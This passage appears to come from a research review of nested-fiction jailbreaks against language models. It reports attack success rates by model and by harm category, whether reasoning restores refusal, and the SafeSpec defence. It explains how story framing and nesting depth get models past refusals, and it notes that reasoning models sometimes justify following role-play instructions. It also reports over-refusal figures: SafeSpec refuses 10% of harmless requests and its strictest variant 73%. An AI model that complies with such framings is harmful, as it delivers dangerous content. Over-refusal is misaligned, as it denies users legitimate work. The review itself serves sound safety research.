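The ASR ranged from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout, and was above 50% for 20 of the 26 models. Size made little difference, with averages of 66.4% for small models and 71.8% for large ones.

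The type of request mattered about as much as the provider. The attack success rate was 95.0% for harmful manipulation and 89.7% for cyberattacks, but 51.5% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers train models more intensively to refuse requests about such weapons. A model can look safer in one study than in another just because a larger share of the first study's requests were about these weapons.

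The 71.3% may be too high. The paper's table of individual models refers to all 40 stories, but the captions for providers and types of harm refer to the ten that worked best, and the overall average is the same in each. If the data cover only the best ten, the ASR for all 40 would be lower. There are also smaller inconsistencies, such as Haiku 4.5 appearing as both 33% and 35%, and the safe and unsafe percentages for Claude Opus 4.1 adding up to only 90%. Errors of this size would not change the broad differences between providers.

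The paper also gives no results for the same requests without a story. Its prompts do more than add a fictional frame, so we can't attribute the whole 71.3% to fiction. The paper does show that nesting isn't necessary for a high ASR on most of these models.

Some of the 26 models also appear in *OpenRT*, which allows a rough comparison between the single-layer stories and DeepInception's nested prompt.

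| Model | Single-layer stories | Nested prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 94% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 99% |

The studies used different requests, and *OpenRT* had a stricter definition of success, which would widen the gaps in the first few rows. But the stricter definition is unlikely to explain a 92-point difference on Qwen3-Max, and it would make DeepSeek-R1's higher figure for the nested prompt more surprising. More plausibly, some developers had trained their models against DeepInception or similar prompts, while the single-layer stories were new to all of them. If so, a prompt's familiarity can matter more than its number of layers.

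Layers may still have an effect. If a single-layer story already has an ASR of 94%, adding layers can raise it by at most 6 points, so even a strong effect would be hard to see. A weaker story might gain much more from a second or third layer. A depth experiment therefore needs a starting story that works on perhaps 20% to 50% of requests, so that the ASR can rise or fall.

The refusals in this study are also hard to interpret. Bisconti and colleagues report that even the resistant models rarely pointed out the harmful content, and usually declined the task or gave a minimal answer. They suspect that these models refused out of general caution and had not detected the attack. Two models with the same ASR at one layer could therefore respond differently to added layers. A model that refuses because a prompt looks odd might refuse more often, while one that has to find the harmful request might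 refuse less often.

### Why one depth can't show the effect of depth

An experimenter has to test a model at two or more depths to measure how depth affects it. An ASR of 80% at five layers could be a large increase from 5% for direct requests, or no increase at all. Ma and colleagues say that models almost always refuse the direct requests, but they don't give a rate for each model. This omission matters most for the distilled models, which they describe as lacking safety alignment and which may have complied with some direct requests.

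In the judge-model figures from Nguyen and colleagues, for example, the ASRs for Vicuna and Llama-2 at five layers are only one request apart. But compared with direct requests, the nested story raised the ASR by 8 points on Vicuna and 30 on Llama-2.

Even comparing direct requests with five-layer prompts wouldn't show how the models behave at the depths in between. One model's ASR might peak at two layers and another's at seven, so their ranking at five layers could reverse at one or ten. The 0% results for RealSafe-R1-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 don't rule out successful attacks at other depths. Haiku's 33% on the single-layer stories shows that a model can resist one nested prompt and still respond harmfully to a simpler story.

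Comparing the effect of depth between families also takes more data than comparing their ASRs at one depth. Suppose an experimenter tests two models at two depths, with 200 separate requests in each of the four groups and ASRs near 50%. The margin of error for one model's ASR at one depth is about 7 points. For the difference between the two models' changes with depth, it is about 14 points, because it combines the random error from all four groups. With only 50 requests per group, that margin would be about 28 points, so only a very large difference between families would be detectable. Using the same requests in all four groups would probably reduce the margin.

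## Whether step-by-step reasoning restores refusal

With nested stories, step-by-step reasoning could work for or against refusal. It gives a model a chance to identify what the innermost character is about to explain, which should lower conditional compliance and therefore the attack success rate (ASR). But it also helps the model keep track of who is telling which story, and so deliver what the user asked for. That should raise retention, and the ASR with it.

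### What each effect would do to the peak

ASR is retention times conditional compliance, so if reasoning cuts conditional compliance by the same proportion at every depth, the peak gets lower but stays at the same depth. If reasoning improves retention, the peak should get higher and move deeper, because models lose few requests in shallow stories, which leaves little for reasoning to improve there.

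The table applies this to the invented figures used earlier to distinguish refused requests from lost ones. One version halves conditional compliance at every depth. Another raises retention at the five depths to 100%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 80%. The last column combines both changes.

| Depth | ASR without reasoning | Half the compliance | Better retention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
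| 3 | 45% | 23% | 49% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| 7 | 30% | 15% | 54% | 27% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 48% | 24% |

With both changes, ASR peaks at depth 7 instead of depth 3, and the peak is lower. ASR nearly halves at depth 3 but rises by a third at depth 10, so an experimenter who tested only one of these depths would draw the wrong conclusion about how reasoning affects ASR overall.

Reasoning might also lower conditional compliance more at some depths than at others. If it helped a model recognize harmful requests at every depth, conditional compliance would stay at 10%. With retention unchanged, ASR would then fall steadily from 10% at depth 1 to 3% at depth 10. If reasoning helped the model recognize requests only in shallow stories, the ASR peak would move deeper even without better retention. These predictions are all inferred from the decomposition, and nobody seems to have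 tested them.

### Comparisons with and without reasoning

Reasoning can restore refusal only if the prompt hasn't already determined whether the model will refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested this on four reasoning models, which each wrote several chains of reasoning for the same prompt. Whether a model refused varied much less once the researchers held the reasoning fixed, so the reasoning influences the outcome and could make refusal either more or less likely.

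*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) found that step-by-step reasoning greatly increased refusal. Young tested ten models with an automated attack that adapts to a model's replies over a conversation. The attack succeeded on 97% of harmful requests to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, but on only 42% to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture and size. Both models faced the same 100 requests, the same attacking model and the same limits on the number and length of conversations. The 55-point gap is far too large to be chance. However, fictional framing is only one of the attack's seven approaches, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

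Young attributes the gap to reasoning alone, arguing that the two models share their architecture, parameters and training data. But they are separate models, and learning to reason took extra training, which may have included extra safety examples. Cogito 2.1, which Young also labels a reasoning model, still had an ASR of 96%. DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the responses, and it agreed with an independent judge on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations. Judging errors at that rate could shift each ASR considerably, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

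A comparison on Grok 4.1 Fast comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) at Cisco ran the same evaluation on the model with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, ASR fell from 88.30% to 43.47% in conversations where the attacker could adapt, and from 34.15% to 23.98% on the same 2,006 single messages. Conley and Chang call their design comparative, not causal, and outsiders can't check what else changes inside a closed product when a customer selects reasoning.

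Reasoning removed about half of the successful attacks in conversations, but only 30% of those in single messages. If nested stories resemble conversations in this respect, reasoning would lower conditional compliance more at greater depths, and the peak could move to a shallower depth. The comparison is weak, though, because an attacker in a conversation can respond to refusals, while a nested prompt is written in advance.

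Other comparisons found almost no effect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li and colleagues) tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 with and without reasoning. The share of responses in which the model itself declined to comply changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning had more effect on how Qwen3-32B refused. Its bare refusals fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, while refusals that cited ethics rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. Most responses in that study were refusals anyway, so reasoning had less room to raise the refusal rate than it did with Grok.

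Role-play prompts are closer to nested fiction, and reasoning may have weakened refusal on them. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three similar general models on 35 kinds of attack. The average attack success rate was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the general ones. On the 17 prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character, the rate was higher for the reasoning models, at 41.5% versus 37.6%.

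| Pair | General model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| Qwen | 26.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama | 59.6% | 65.9% |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models sometimes use their reasoning to justify following the role-play instructions. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the models in each pair aren't closely matched. The general Qwen model specialises in coding, and the reasoning Llama model has 49 billion parameters while the general one has 70 billion. Still, these results give no sign that reasoning makes a single fictional frame less effective.

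### A nested prompt on three pairs of models

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, ran DeepInception's nested prompt on three pairs of models. They recorded how often each model responded to the request, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. Only responses that scored 5 counted towards the attack success rate (ASR). The last column shows ASR divided by the response rate, which is the share of responses that scored 5.

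| Model | Type | Response rate | ASR | Responses with the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 69.4% | 59.1% | 85% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 59.2% | 27.0% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 94.0% | 82.0% | 87% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning | 92.0% | 50.0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 64.0% | 38.0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 61.9% | 32.4% | 52% |

The reasoning models responded nearly as often as the general ones, but far fewer of the responses from o1-preview and QwQ received the top score. Reasoning seems to have affected the content of these models' stories more than whether they wrote one. In the lower-scoring responses, the model could have refused within the story, lost track of the request or answered poorly, though the last two are less likely for models that are good at following complicated instructions.

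The paper says the test set has 520 requests, but these results probably come from a smaller sample, because no whole number of successes out of 520 rounds to 82.0% or 38.0%. All the figures for QwQ, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 would fit a sample of 50. With a sample that small, the 32-point gap between the two Qwen models is still too large to be chance, but the 6-point gap between the DeepSeek models could be. Ma and colleagues also found R1 and V3 nearly tied on this prompt.

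Lu and colleagues also tested their own attack, which develops a single story over a conversation and so stays at depth 1. Its ASR was 71.2% on o1-preview compared with 87.7% on GPT-4o, 73.4% on QwQ compared with 85.3% on Qwen2.5-32B, and 82.6% on R1 compared with 89.4% on V3. The reasoning model had the lower ASR in every pair, but all three reasoning models complied with most requests. On o1-preview, the single story succeeded more than twice as often as the nested prompt.

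### Fewer successes but possibly more detail

An answer can be harmful enough for the top score and still vary in how much practical help it gives. Lu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes jailbreaks succeed less often but makes the successful ones worse. In their model, the harmfulness of a text depends on its topics and on how much detail it gives about each one:

harmfulness = Σ (harm of the topic × level of detail)

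The expected harm of a response is then

expected harm = V × H

Among content the model classifies as safe to write, V is the share that people would consider dangerous, and H is the average harmfulness of that share. Reasoning lowers V but raises H by adding detail. Suppose V falls from 50% to 40% while H rises from 2 to 3. Expected harm, V × H, would rise from 1.0 to 1.2, even though dangerous content would be less common.

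Lu and colleagues derive these effects mathematically, but they assume much of the result. In their proof, each step of reasoning can remove content from what the model treats as safe but never add any. This rules out cases where reasoning leads a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, which Krishna and colleagues suspect happens with role-play. The proof also assumes the increase in detail, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

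In one experiment, judges saw two models' responses to the same request and chose the more harmful and specific one. With draws counted as half a win, o1-preview won 63% of the comparisons judged by five volunteers and between 53% and 59% of those judged by three models. QwQ was roughly level with Qwen2.5-32B, winning 51% with the volunteers and 44% to 53% with the judge models. R1 won between 50% and 63% of its comparisons with V3, which only judge models assessed. Only the OpenAI pair's results consistently support the claim about extra detail. That claim doesn't conflict with o1-preview's lower ASR, because two responses can both score 5 even when one is much more detailed.

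Another measure in the paper, which uses a separate scoring model, may contradict the claim. The paper defines a ratio above 1 to mean that the first model in a pair is safer. The ratio for o1-preview against GPT-4o is 9.38, yet Lu and colleagues count it as evidence that reasoning models are more harmful. Either the definition or the interpretation must be wrong.

They also asked general models to reason step by step. This is a cleaner test of reasoning than comparing two separately trained models, because only the prompt changes. Every model they tried responded to fewer of the harmful requests when prompted this way. It is unclear whether the remaining responses became more harmful, because the paper's text and a caption give opposite interpretations of the same ratios.

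If reasoning does improve harmful answers, it could help most in deep stories, where answers would otherwise start to lose coherence. This would be another reason to expect the peak to come at a greater depth. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that a long stretch of harmless reasoning can weaken refusal. A ten-layer story contains a lot of harmless structure to reason about, so any protection that reasoning provides might weaken as layers are added.

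### A safety check inserted during reasoning

Qwen3-32B often reasons through a five-layer story and then complies. In *SafeSpec*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepInception's prompt on this model with 100 harmful requests and measured an attack success rate of 62%. The rate fell to 4% when they added a safety check that could interrupt the model as it wrote.

The check builds on a technique for making models faster, in which a small model drafts each segment of text and a large model approves or rewrites it. Xu and colleagues added a classifier that uses the large model's internal state to rate how safe each segment is. If the rating is too low, the system deletes the segment and inserts a reminder to look for harmful content and refuse if there is any. It then generates 20 continuations and keeps the one rated safest.

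They also tested simpler defences and versions of the check with parts removed. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of safe questions that can sound dangerous.

| Version | ASR for the nested prompt | Average ASR for seven attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62% | 65% | 1% |
| Reminder in the initial instructions only | 6% | 31% | 8% |
| Full SafeSpec | 4% | 7% | 10% |
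| SafeSpec with one continuation instead of 20 | 24% | 27% | 8% |
| SafeSpec without the inserted reminder | 54% | 44% | 6% |
| Refusal as soon as the classifier objects | 0% | 1% | 73% |

Most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) on the nested prompt comes from the reminder. Without it, generating 20 continuations barely lowers ASR. A plain reminder at the start, with no classifier, lowers ASR about as much as the full SafeSpec system. SafeSpec outperforms the plain reminder on the other attacks, several of which the reminder did little to stop.

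One printed example helps explain this result. Qwen3-32B began its reasoning by working out the five layers and noting that it would have to follow every character. After the system inserted the reminder, the model identified the harmful request and refused. It had evidently been treating the prompt as a problem of story structure, and had not lost track of the request. Together with the results for the plain reminder, this single example suggests that reasoning restores refusal when something directs it towards safety, and may otherwise just help with the story.

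The 4% is probably optimistic for unfamiliar stories. Xu and colleagues trained the classifier partly on 520 prompts made with DeepInception's method. The test used different harmful requests but the same story structure, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the structure. The plain reminder involved no such training, so its 6% is better evidence that the model itself can recognise the harmful request.

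The rise in refused harmless requests, from 1% to 10%, is a substantial drawback. The rate would be far higher if the system refused every request the classifier flagged, since the classifier wrongly flagged most of these harmless requests. Effects on other tasks were smaller, with accuracy falling by 2 points or less on two mathematics tests and by 6 points on a set of difficult science questions. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless nested stories, which is the effect that would matter to a novelist. The reminder might also make the model refuse a five-layer story about bread.

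### Safety training, hidden reasoning and filters

The contrast between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and RealSafe-R1-8B showed that safety training can matter much more than whether a model reasons. A similar difference in training could easily explain a gap between a reasoning model and a general one, which weakens the evidence from Kimi K2 and from the pairs that Lu and Krishna tested. Switching reasoning on and off in one model avoids most of this problem, but the effect in those comparisons ranged from almost nothing to 45 points.

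Some developers hide their models' full reasoning, so an experimenter can't see whether o1-preview detected the harmful request or merely wrote a vague story. Anyone can read the reasoning of open models such as Qwen3-32B, but a model could work out the harmful content there and then refuse in its answer. A judge given only the answer would count this as a refusal, even though the user could read the harmful content.

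A response blocked by an external filter can also look like a refusal by the model. Young tested models through cloud services and couldn't distinguish the models' own refusals from the provider's blocks. Lu and colleagues ran at least some of their o1-preview tests on Microsoft's Azure platform, which has its own filter. An experiment on nesting depth could count filtered responses separately, as Li and colleagues did in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*.

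Reasoning probably makes refusal more likely on some models, especially in long conversations. The evidence that it does so for fictional prompts is weaker. Reasoning models did better on Lu's nested prompt but slightly worse on Krishna's role-play prompts. Qwen3-32B complied with most five-layer requests until it received a reminder.

### No depth experiment on a reasoning model

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that tests a reasoning model at more than one nesting depth. SafeSpec and *HAUNTATTACK* both used five layers, and Lu and colleagues used DeepInception's default settings, so their results don't show whether reasoning moves the peak.

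Qwen3-32B would be a good model for such an experiment. Its reasoning is readable and can be switched off, and its ASR of 62% at five layers leaves room to rise or fall. The experimenter would run the same requests at several depths with reasoning on and off, and count how many the model fulfilled, refused or lost track of.
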